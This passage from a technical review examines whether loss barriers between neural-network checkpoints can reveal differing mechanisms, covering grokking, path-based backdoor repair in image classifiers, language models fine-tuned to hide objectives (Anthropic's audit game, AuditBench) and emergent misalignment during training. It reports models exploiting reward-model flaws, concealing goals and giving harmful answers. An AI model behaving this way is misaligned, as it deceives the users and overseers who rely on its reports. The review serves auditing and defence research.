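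Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, arguing that training may be unable to follow a path even if the loss along it is flat. They used Draxler and colleagues' method to build low-loss paths between CIFAR-10 image classifiers, then measured how sharply the loss curves upwards around each path. The curvature increased towards the middle, so a small step off the path raised the loss more there than near the ends.

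Stochastic gradient descent constantly takes small, noisy steps. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the effect of this noise with the loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along a valley, x is the distance from its floor and g(y) is the steepness of its walls. The floor is level, but noise of strength T acts like an additional loss of T·ln g(y). Doubling the steepness adds about 0.69T, so the model drifts towards places where the walls are less steep. They call this an entropic barrier.

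To test the idea, they started networks partway along a path and moved them back onto it after every 15 training steps. The networks slid towards the nearest end, even when the loss there was slightly higher. The networks moved faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, both of which make training noisier.

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may separate solutions that generalise from solutions that overfit, but they didn't test this. Evidence from grokking suggests otherwise. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier measurements in which generalising solutions took up far more volume than memorising ones. The number of available solutions did not fall sharply between the two, and the training loss fell steadily. They conclude that neither a large entropic barrier nor a large loss barrier delays grokking. In their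 own experiments, the weights moved very slowly once the network had memorised its examples.

The two findings can both be true, because the force that Di Carlo and colleagues describe depends on noise. Nanda and colleagues used all training examples at every step, so their training had no noise from random batches. Lin and Wang did the same in their main experiments. Entropic barriers may still matter for larger models, which people train on small random batches. But these barriers affect where training goes, and an auditor who measures only the loss along a path wouldn't detect them.

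*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the drift during grokking as a random walk across the zero-loss set towards its widest part. A random walk needs noise, so it cannot easily explain grokking in runs without random batches or dropout.

### The straight line from memorising to grokking

An auditor who interpolates between two checkpoints tests the straight line between them, whereas the evidence above is about curved paths. The averaging model does have zero training loss along the straight line from its memorising solution to its generalising one, but only because its output is linear in its weights.

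The closest measurement in a real network is in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), which plots the loss along a straight line through a network's initial weights and its weights just after grokking. The training loss has two low points on this line, but only one also has low validation loss. This shows that the training loss can rise between a solution that generalises and one that doesn't. However, the line was chosen to pass through the untrained network, and the low point that doesn't generalise is not a checkpoint that training reached.

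*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, in networks learning modular arithmetic, a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in the weights during training. The weights therefore followed a fairly straight path, which is a reason to expect a lower barrier between checkpoints of one run. The remaining 17% to 32% could still include a bend around a region of high loss.

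As with the cue-reliant and cue-free image classifiers, a low-loss curved path can thus join a memorising network to a grokked one. It remains unproven whether a straight path can. A researcher could test this with little compute by saving checkpoints at epochs 1,400 and 14,000 of a run like Nanda and colleagues', averaging the two checkpoints' weights and measuring the loss on the training pairs.

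### Two correct adders with different circuits

The possible false alarm could arise when two networks have both finished grokking. Suppose network A adds with frequency 14 and network B with frequency 35, and both are confidently right on all 12,769 pairs. A and B respond in the same way to any change in the two input numbers, so they have the same invariances and are mechanistically similar in Lubana and colleagues' sense. By Conjecture 1, some architectural symmetry should therefore be able to remove any barrier between them.

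Reordering neurons cannot turn A into B, because a neuron that responds to a wave of frequency 14 still does so after moving to another place in the list. Rotating the residual stream cannot do it either. Rotation replaces each stored number with a weighted sum of all of them, and any weighted sum of waves with frequency 14 is another wave with frequency 14.

One way to convert A's frequency from 14 to 35 is to multiply both inputs by 59 modulo 113, let A add them, and undo the multiplication at the output. The answer is still a + b, but the network now uses frequency 35 in terms of the original inputs, because 14 × 59 = 826, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 113. Reordering the rows of the tables that represent input and output numbers would build this change into the weights.

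But this leaves the function unchanged only because the network performs addition. It would change the outputs of most other networks, so it is not an architectural symmetry. It also wouldn't match most pairs of networks that use five frequencies each. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies, and multiplication can turn any set of five into at most 55 others.

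The lack of a suitable symmetry does not guarantee a barrier. Suppose A and B each have one hidden layer in which half the units are unused and have zero weights. Reordering can pair A's working units with B's unused ones, and vice versa. At a fraction a of the way from A to B, the blend then runs both circuits, A's at (1 − a)² of its full strength and B's at a². Both circuits score the right answer highest, so the blend is right everywhere on the line. At the midpoint, its top score is half what it is at either end, so the loss may rise slightly.

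The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has less room for this, because 433 of its 512 neurons each closely follow a single frequency. Many of A's working neurons would have to share a position with working neurons in B that follow a different frequency, and averaging two such neurons could damage both circuits.

Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that networks much like Nanda and colleagues' often add by a different algorithm. They call the algorithm described above the clock, and the alternative the pizza.

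A network that uses the pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2. They are at 240 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint is at 210 degrees. The pair 1 and 1, which also adds up to 2, has its midpoint at 30 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network reads the answer from that line. The method fails for 8 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the clock and have their midpoint at the centre. A network can handle such pairs by using several frequencies.

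As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, the algorithm it tended to learn switched sharply between the clock and the pizza. A small change in design could therefore produce a network that uses a different circuit but still adds correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether these are different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. In a pizza network with modulus 59, one group of neurons had frequency 15, so its wave repeated about every 3.9 numbers. A neuron in this group that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. In both kinds of network, each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together identify it. A barrier between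 a clock and a pizza could therefore correctly indicate different circuits but be a false alarm about the more abstract method.

No published study appears to have aligned two adders with different frequencies, or a clock and a pizza, and measured the barrier on the straight line between them. The nearest evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who found low-loss curves between independently trained adders. They did not compare the networks' frequencies, which may well have differed.

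### Barriers that disappear when runs separate late

Lin and Wang measured many straight-line barriers between networks that had grokked, but didn't examine the networks' circuits. They used three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, finding the parity of three relevant bits among 50, and adding modulo 67. After a network had memorised its training data, they changed the weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They call this temporary change a pulse, and they tried ten pulse sizes at each starting point, with the points 25 epochs apart. This produced 239,260 branches from 70 baseline runs.

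They saved the baseline and each branch when it first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the line between the two. They didn't align the neurons, because the two networks had shared their training up to the pulse.

Early pulses often led to a checkpoint separated from the baseline by a barrier, and when the branch generalised followed no clear pattern. With later pulses, the barriers fell towards zero and the timing followed a pattern. Stronger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and stronger decreases made it generalise later. In one run of the odd-and-even task, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still no better than guessing. A late pulse could therefore change when the network generalised, but hardly changed which connected region it ended up in.

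The pattern resembles Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies of a network become linearly connected if they separate late enough. For the two parity tasks, Lin and Wang selected runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise in accuracy. On the first task, 105 of 1,000 runs were suitable, and they kept 30. On the second, they kept 24 of 508. On modular addition, they used all 16 seeds and found the same late fall in the barriers. These barriers had already become low well before the timing became orderly.

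A barrier here depends at least partly on when the two runs separated. It might also reflect a difference in circuits, since an early pulse could push a network towards other frequencies. Comparing frequencies in Lin and Wang's modular-addition checkpoints would test this. If branches with high barriers used different frequencies from the baseline and branches without barriers used the same ones, the barriers would reflect differences in the circuit. If the frequencies matched in both cases, the early barriers would be false alarms, unless aligning the neurons removed them.

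### Training barriers and test barriers can disagree

Lin and Wang repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97 with a different regulariser, an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss. This time they measured barriers on both the training data and the test data. The barrier in the training loss was clear for early pulses and fell towards zero for later ones. The barrier in the test loss was close to zero for most of the range. Lin and Wang show this for only a few seeds.

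They don't explain the disagreement, but it could arise because a barrier is measured relative to the losses at the two ends. Networks that have just reached 95% test accuracy may have a test loss of 0.30 and a training loss of 0.01. If the blend halfway between them has a loss of 0.30 on both datasets, the loss rises by 0.29 on the training data and by zero on the test data.

What an auditor can learn from a barrier therefore depends on the data used to measure it. A memorising checkpoint and a grokked one both do well on the training pairs, so if the loss were flat along the line between them, the auditor would miss the difference. On unseen pairs, the auditor can see the difference from the two endpoint losses, even if the loss falls steadily from one checkpoint to the other and the barrier is zero.

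## Backdoored image classifiers and repair along a low-loss path

An auditor can tell a memorising network from a grokked one by testing both on new examples. A backdoored network also passes this test, because the backdoor affects its output only on inputs that contain the trigger. Since 2020, researchers have used low-loss paths between image classifiers to remove such backdoors, which is a different task from finding them. In this section, a network's mechanism means the input attributes it relies on, including the trigger if the network is backdoored.

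### A patch that forces one label

In the classic image backdoor, an attacker adds a small patch, such as a white square, to the corner of some training photographs and changes their labels to one chosen class, whatever the photographs show. The network learns the ordinary classes from the unaltered photographs, and it learns from the altered ones to predict the attacker's class when the patch is present. The patch resembles the planted cues in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, except that those cues matched the photograph's true class, while the patch overrides it.

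In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) put such a patch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained two VGG networks on the resulting dataset. The networks classified 85% and 87% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 88% for an untampered network. On photographs with the patch, they predicted the attacker's class 99.93% and 98% of the time. The accuracy of two untampered networks on clean photographs also differed by two percentage points, so the small loss of accuracy would not reveal the backdoor.

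### Joining two suspect models

Zhao and colleagues designed their repair for a user who has downloaded two networks of the same design, suspects that both have a backdoor, and has only a small set of trustworthy images. The repair doesn't require a clean network, unlike the method of diluting a backdoor by averaging the model with clean ones.

The user joins the two networks, A and B, with the quadratic curve (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B, which Lubana and colleagues later used. The user trains only M, the weights that bend the curve, using Garipov and colleagues' method for 100 passes over the clean images. The user then keeps one network between the curve's two ends as the repaired model.

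On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% at both ends of the curve to almost 0% at t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, and it stayed low at most points in between. Clean accuracy at those two points was similar to that of the original networks. Clean accuracy is usually lowest near t = 0.5, the point farthest from both trained networks, so the most useful repaired networks were near the ends. At t = 0.1, the weights in the formula are 81% for A, 18% for M and 1% for B.

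Away from the ends of the path, the error on patched photographs, measured against their true labels, roughly tracked the error on clean ones. So the repaired networks had gone back to classifying the photograph, rather than just replacing one wrong answer with another.

### Comparison with other repairs

The clean images came from the original test sets, and Zhao and colleagues measured the results on 5,000 other test images. They compared the curve with four alternatives that used the same clean images or none:

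- fine-tuning a backdoored network;
- training a new network from scratch;
- pruning, which here means removing the filters that seem to matter least and then fine-tuning;
- adding random noise to the weights, on the scale of the differences between A and B.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate. The study used a ResNet on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

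| Method | CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | CIFAR-10, 50 images | SVHN, 2,500 images | SVHN, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 88% / 1.1% | 63% / 2.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 82% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 96% / 14% | 76% / 60% |
| New network | 50% / 0.4% | 20% / 2.1% | 87% / 3% | 12% / 3.9% |
| Pruning | 88% / 43% | 81% / 82% | 96% / 80% | 89% / 94% |
| Noise added to A | 21% / 97% | 21% / 97% | 13% / 51% | 13% / 51% |

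Of the other methods, fine-tuning came closest to matching the curve. On CIFAR-10 it removed the backdoor about as well as the curve but lost more clean accuracy. On SVHN with 250 images, both methods kept 89% clean accuracy, but the patch still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% of the time on the curve.

The curve did not always give the highest clean accuracy. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 images, clean accuracy was 83% after fine-tuning and 77% on the curve, but the attack success rate was 20% after fine-tuning and only 2.3% on the curve.

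The network with added noise has only 21% clean accuracy, so it may be giving the attacker's class to most images, patched or not. That would also produce the 97% attack success rate, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that a random move in weight space does not remove a backdoor. The noise test does show that a random move of this size ruins the network, so the curve's success isn't due only to moving away from A.

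Anyone repairing a network this way must also choose which point on the curve to keep. The study reports the network at t = 0.1 for one combination of design and dataset, at 0.2 for two others and at 0.7 for the fourth. A user without the trigger could compare clean accuracy at these points but not attack success. The choice matters less when the backdoor fails along most of the curve, as it did in this study.

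Zhao and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, trained a curve of backdoored networks, and released the two networks at its ends. A new curve fitted to the user's clean images still removed the backdoor, but over a shorter part of the curve, roughly from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75.

If the user has only one suspect network, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean images and joining the two networks with a curve. In their example, the patch no longer worked on the fine-tuned copy. When the curve was trained on 250 images, the patch also stopped working a quarter of the way along it, but the network at that point had lower clean accuracy than the fine-tuned copy, so the copy was the better choice.

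### Why the backdoor disappears

The user fits the curve to clean images only, so a network between its two ends can ignore the patch without raising the training loss. But the loss doesn't directly penalize responding to the patch either, which is why fine-tuning on clean images often left intact the cues that Lubana and colleagues had planted.

A model with two weights shows that clean training alone isn't enough. Suppose the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is the right answer and x2 is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Two backdoored models have weights (1, 7) and (1, 5), and M starts halfway between them at (1, 6). On clean data x2 is always 0, so changing w2 doesn't affect the loss and M never moves. Every model on the curve then has w2 between 5 and 7, so they all keep the backdoor.

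A deep network differs from this model because blending two separately trained networks damages both. Their neurons are in different orders, so a blend mixes unrelated units and disrupts both the response to the patch and the ordinary features. Training M on clean images then rebuilds only the ordinary features. If this explanation is right, the backdoor should survive when the two ends are already in the same basin, where blending does little damage.

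Zhao and colleagues offer a more limited explanation based on input gradients, which measure how a network's loss responds to small changes in each pixel. The gradients of networks along the curve stayed fairly similar to those of the end networks on clean images but were much less similar on patched images. This confirms that the networks on the curve treat the patch differently, though it doesn't explain why.

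Useful behaviour can disappear along the curve in the same way. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues joined networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images with tiny changes designed to fool it. They fitted the curve using ordinary images. Loss on ordinary images stayed flat along the curve, but the networks between the ends resisted such attacks less well than either end. A user who repairs a model with a clean sample may therefore lose any good behaviour that the sample doesn't test.

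In that experiment, the loss on attacked images had a barrier along the curve even when both ends were robust, so the barrier did not indicate that only one end was robust. Zhao and colleagues could find a robust curve by training it on attacked images. The barrier therefore depended on how they fitted the curve as well as on which networks it joined.

### Scrambling the neurons on purpose

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used clean images to fit a curve between a backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy in the same basin. The loss on triggered images stayed low along the curve, so the backdoor survived, as the explanation based on blending predicts.

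Their defence creates the missing damage deliberately, by doing the opposite of alignment. Peng and colleagues reorder the neurons in a copy of the backdoored network so that they match the original as badly as possible. One backdoored network can then supply both ends of the curve. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and, layer by layer, find the order of the copy's neurons that makes their responses differ most from those of the original.
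2. Fit a quadratic curve between the original and the scrambled copy on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4. It responds much less to the trigger, but it has also lost clean accuracy.
3. Reorder this network's neurons to match the original as well as possible, fit a second curve between the two, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy.
4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the whole procedure, for three rounds in total.

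The two models at the ends of the first curve compute exactly the same function, including the backdoor, but their neurons are in different positions. The backdoor can still disappear along the curve between them, which is good evidence that mismatched neurons break it.

Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem about the curve, but it shows less than the experiments do. Under certain conditions, a worse match between the neurons at the two ends raises the upper limit on the average loss along the curve, but not necessarily the loss itself. The theorem also applies to clean and triggered images alike, so it can't explain why the method damages the backdoor more than the ordinary features.

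Peng and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 15%. With 5% of the clean training data, the method met this threshold in all their tests on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for the classic patch.

| Dataset | Training images with the patch | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
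|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.6% → 89.2% | 88.7% → 1.9% |
| ImageNet100 | 1% | 84.6% → 78.1% | 99.9% → 0.1% |

The threshold is generous, since one backdoor on ImageNet100 still worked on 12.6% of triggered images after the repair, and an attacker who could try several images would probably succeed. The loss in clean accuracy also varied and reached nine points in one ImageNet100 test. Another method, which trains a network to unlearn its trigger, usually left a lower attack success rate on ImageNet100, but its clean accuracy was lower in every test there, and in one test the attack still worked 39% of the time.

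In the same comparison, Zhao and colleagues' method failed to remove some backdoors, including several invented after 2020. Peng and colleagues tested only the one-network form of the method, which joins the backdoored network to a fine-tuned copy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the two-network form would have worked.

The newer method can also repair networks trained without class labels, because the user fits the curves with the network's original training procedure. Peng and colleagues tried it on a backdoored version of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The attack success rate fell from over 97% to under 2% on three image datasets, while clean accuracy fell by up to six points. When attackers knew about the defence and trained image classifiers to resist it, the attack success rate after repair was still below 10%.

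### How far a repaired network has moved

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that an attack success rate near zero does not prove that a repair has completely removed the backdoor. They moved the weights of repaired networks in a straight line towards those of the backdoored original and measured how soon the trigger began to work again.

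One experiment compared several standard repairs with an ideal one, in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with the right labels. After the ideal repair, the trigger worked at most 2% of the time on an equal blend of the repaired and backdoored networks, and it started to work again only when the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the blend. After the standard repairs, the trigger worked more than 20% of the time once the backdoored network made up more than half of the blend.

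There was therefore a large barrier on triggered images between the backdoored network and the ideal repair. If we measure error as the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, it is near 0% for the backdoored network and near 100% for the repaired one. A steady change between them would give about 50% at the midpoint, but the measured error was at least 98%. There was no such barrier between the ideal repair and the standard ones, so all the repaired networks were in one region, with the backdoored network outside it.

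Min and colleagues used this to improve the repair. Their method steps partway back towards the backdoored network, computes the weight change that would reduce the response to the trigger at that point, and applies it to the repaired network. This moves the repaired network further along the line, away from the backdoored one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the average success rate of four attacks was 2.2% after the repair, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The defender needs an approximate reconstruction of the trigger, but not the real trigger.

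### Why a repair doesn't detect the backdoor

A user cannot learn from any of these repairs whether the network had a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also joined pairs of untampered networks with curves fitted to small clean samples. Clean accuracy dipped in the middle of the curve by at most 5 points with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and at most 10 points with 1,000. Curves between backdoored networks behave similarly on clean images, so a user would need triggered images to see the difference.

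A user can benefit from repairing a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, much as people boil water without testing it first. The repair sacrifices some accuracy on clean inputs, even if the model had no backdoor to remove. An auditor who has to report whether a supplier tampered with a model can't find out by repairing it.

Min and colleagues measured the barrier on triggered images, but this doesn't solve the auditor's problem either, because anyone who has triggered images can run the suspect model on them and see the wrong labels directly. Measuring the barrier on triggered images is useful for judging a repair once the defender knows about the backdoor.

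### The missing test of barriers as detectors

No published study appears to have used the height of the loss barrier between two models to detect a backdoor in one of them, so there are no rates of false alarms or missed backdoors to report.

Both kinds of error seem likely on clean data. Separately trained networks usually have a high barrier between them before alignment, whether or not one has a backdoor. A backdoor can also leave the clean loss flat along the whole line, as in the tampered three-weight model whose third input is 0 in all ordinary data. To measure the error rates, researchers would need to compare many clean and backdoored networks, all trained with the same recipe, with a trusted network after alignment.

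Established backdoor detectors don't need a path between two models. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, funded work on finding backdoors from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main strategies. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and the other is to work backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger. The report also describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags a model may have found a real weakness that nobody planted.

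The closest test based on the loss landscape examines the region around a single model. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) move a model's weights in a few small steps, each chosen to raise the loss on a random batch of training data, and record how sharply the loss rises after each step. This sharpness stays steady if the model is in a wide, flat region, but soon increases if the region is narrow. Tan and colleagues report that the test flagged backdoored models that both test accuracy and older measures of sharpness missed.

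To use that test, an auditor needs the training data, either directly or through a cryptographic proof from the supplier, and must trust that the supplier hasn't altered them. The test also flags models that have merely overfitted, so a flagged model does not necessarily have a backdoor.

Loss barriers have shown some promise for detecting suspicious inputs. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) keeps the network fixed and measures the loss along a path from one image to another. The barrier is generally higher between a natural image and one altered to fool the network than between two natural images, and a simple classifier can use the shape of the loss curve to detect altered images. This method screens a model's inputs, so it would find nothing to flag for an auditor who has only clean images.

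## Language models fine-tuned to hide an objective

Fine-tuning can give a language model a goal that affects many kinds of answer, and can also train the model not to reveal that goal. An image backdoor is narrower, since it forces one wrong label when one patch appears. Researchers have built language models with hidden objectives so that auditors can practise on them. These models would suit a test of loss barriers, because an auditor often has the base model to compare with the fine-tuned one. In this section, a model's mechanism means the internal computation behind its answers, including any part that serves a hidden objective.

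### Models built for practice audits

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku to hide an objective. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 flaws in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the chatbot on documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. In parallel, they trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour. The chatbot also exploited the other five flaws, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring highly and not just 47 separate habits.

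Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three traced its odd behaviour to the reward-model flaws and listed all 52. Each of the three found the small set of training documents that described the flaws. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, since a real model's training data may contain no such documents.

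In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two methods of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it.

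All of the models started from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and there are smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns an adapter, a set of changes to add to those weights. The change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so training adjusts far fewer numbers than the matrix contains. They trained one adapter to produce the behaviour and a second to discourage the model from confessing to it. The finished model adds both adapters to the original weights.

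To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. Its success rate was 35.5% when it could only chat with the model and 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

None of the techniques in Anthropic's account measures a loss barrier, and neither does any of the 13 tool configurations in *AuditBench*. Later work on the *AuditBench* models has also used other methods. *LoRAcles*, for instance, trains language models to read an adapter's weights and answer questions about them. So there is no record of how well loss barriers would have worked in these audits, but a short calculation suggests they would have helped little.

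### Short steps and small barriers

A barrier is a hump in the loss, and a hump requires the loss to curve downwards somewhere along the line. Suppose the line from the base model to the fine-tuned one has length d, and the curvature (the second derivative of the loss along the line) never falls below −k. Then

barrier ≤ k·d²/8.

To see why, let g(s) be the loss at distance s from the base model, minus the value it would have if it changed at a constant rate between the two ends. The barrier is the highest value of g. The parabola q(s) = (k/2)·s·(d − s) has curvature −k throughout, and both g and q are 0 at the two ends. The difference g − q is also 0 there and never curves downwards, so it cannot rise above 0 in between. The barrier is therefore at most the peak of q, which is k·d²/8 at the midpoint.

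With k = 0.08 and d = 1, the barrier is at most 0.01. Halving d lowers this limit to 0.0025. The derivation doesn't depend on what the fine-tuning taught, so the limit is the same whether the model learned to write poems or to deceive its users.

Rearranging the formula gives the shortest distance at which a barrier of a given height is possible. With the same k, a barrier of 0.5 requires the two models to be at least 7.1 apart. Nobody knows k for a large model in advance, and the limit is useless if the loss curves sharply or the models are far apart.

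Measurements on real language models are consistent with this. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated between the weights of base models and their chat versions and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss changed steadily between the base and chat versions, whose losses differed by only 0.04 to 0.09. Chat training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, yet there was no visible hump in the loss between the two versions.

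The loss did rise sharply for models that had changed more. It rose by 2.68 for Llama-3.2-1B, whose chat version's weights differed from the base by about 16%, and by 6.7 to 7.8 for versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with long additional training on code or mathematics. These rises are measured from the further-trained model's loss, so they aren't strictly loss barriers. But *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports the same contrast in performance. It found no pronounced barrier after long fine-tuning on mathematics problems, but severe barriers between Qwen2.5 base models and the coding models trained from them.

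*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between pairs of LoRA-trained models also rose with longer training, though it stayed below 0.35 even when the models were heavily overfitted. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, barriers tended to be higher between OLMo models that were farther apart, but the pattern was unclear for BERT models.

An auditor who relied on loss barriers would therefore tend to flag the models with the most additional training. A harmless coding model could have a huge barrier between it and its base model, while a model briefly trained to hide an objective could have none.

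### Triggers too rare to affect the average

Some hidden behaviours appear only in unusual circumstances. One *AuditBench* model is unduly positive only when the user claims to work on safety at Anthropic. If such inputs make up a share p of the test data, the loss at each point on the line is

L = (1 − p)·L(ordinary inputs) + p·L(triggered inputs).

The highest point of a sum can't exceed the sum of the highest points, so

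barrier ≤ (1 − p)·barrier(ordinary) + p·barrier(triggered).

The triggered inputs therefore add at most p times their own barrier. If one input in a million contains the trigger and the barrier on those inputs is 10, which is very large, they add at most 0.00001.

Sampling error would hide a difference that small. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, the average over 10,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.01, a thousand times larger than the effect. Using the same inputs at every point on the line cancels some of this noise. But a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no triggered inputs, in which case the measurement provides no information about the trigger.

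This limit doesn't apply to behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The agent in *AuditBench* could already find those reliably by chatting with the model, so testing for a barrier would help least with these behaviours, even though it would be most likely to detect them.

### Typical directions and worst-case directions

The two limits concern the loss, but safety can change a lot even when the loss changes little. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* explains this by comparing directions in weight space. A most-case direction is chosen at random and represents the great majority of directions. The worst-case direction is the most damaging one that optimisation finds. The study moved models with 7 to 8 billion weights along both and measured the share of questions they answered correctly or safely.

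Along random directions, the scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The study calls this shape a basin, but Neyshabur and colleagues define the word differently. The flat region appears mainly in scores that count each answer as right or wrong. When the study measured the probabilities that a model gives to its answers, the curve was smooth.

Every ability collapsed after a very small step along the worst-case direction. The study found that Qwen2.5-7B stayed at least 90% safe on a set of harmful requests after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to each weight. Across about seven billion weights, that noise moves the model a distance of roughly 250. For a model with such noise added, the study also proves a lower limit on safety after a move in any direction. Starting from 90%, this limit drops to about 50% after a move of only 0.004.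 The real model may well do better than the limit, but its tolerance of random noise gives almost no protection against a deliberately chosen direction.

Fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. The study compared three cases with Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Training on data much like the original:** safety held up about as well as along a random direction.
- **Training on a general set of instructions:** safety declined sooner, although the data were not designed to be harmful.
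- **Ten steps of training on harmful requests:** safety collapsed quickly, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

The last case is the most worrying for auditors, because one who tested only mathematics, coding and general knowledge along the line from the original model to the harmful one would find nothing wrong.

### Misalignment that appears partway through training

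Checkpoints from one training run can show when a behaviour emerges. In 2025, researchers reported that language models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a behaviour they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for when this behaviour emerges during training.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, and trained matching copies on secure code as controls. Each run lasted about 40 steps. At regular checkpoints, each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, continued with "end the friendship"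 after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

Two models became misaligned in both runs and three others in only one, for a total of seven misaligned runs. For each of these runs, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than its control, and how much of the coding task it had learned by then.

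| Model | Seed | Last aligned checkpoint | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned, but misalignment did not always come late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after a fifth of its training steps.

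The hard case for an auditor is the second DeepSeek-V3.1 run, where the step 8 and final checkpoints are equally good at the task but only the final one is misaligned. They are close together in training, so the distance between them is probably short and any barrier small. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure barriers, but the training run is itself a path from an aligned model to a misaligned one, and task performance hardly changes along its later part. Grokking has the same structure, except that the later checkpoint is the better one.

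An aligned score at an early checkpoint doesn't prove that the misaligned mechanism is absent. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained model, so later training steps may only have made an existing tendency easier to see. The early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, did no worse than its control.

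The timing also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the task. No checkpoint at 90% of the task or more had an aligned score. This is less surprising than the result for code, because bad medical advice directly concerns harm and safety, which many of the test sentences are about.

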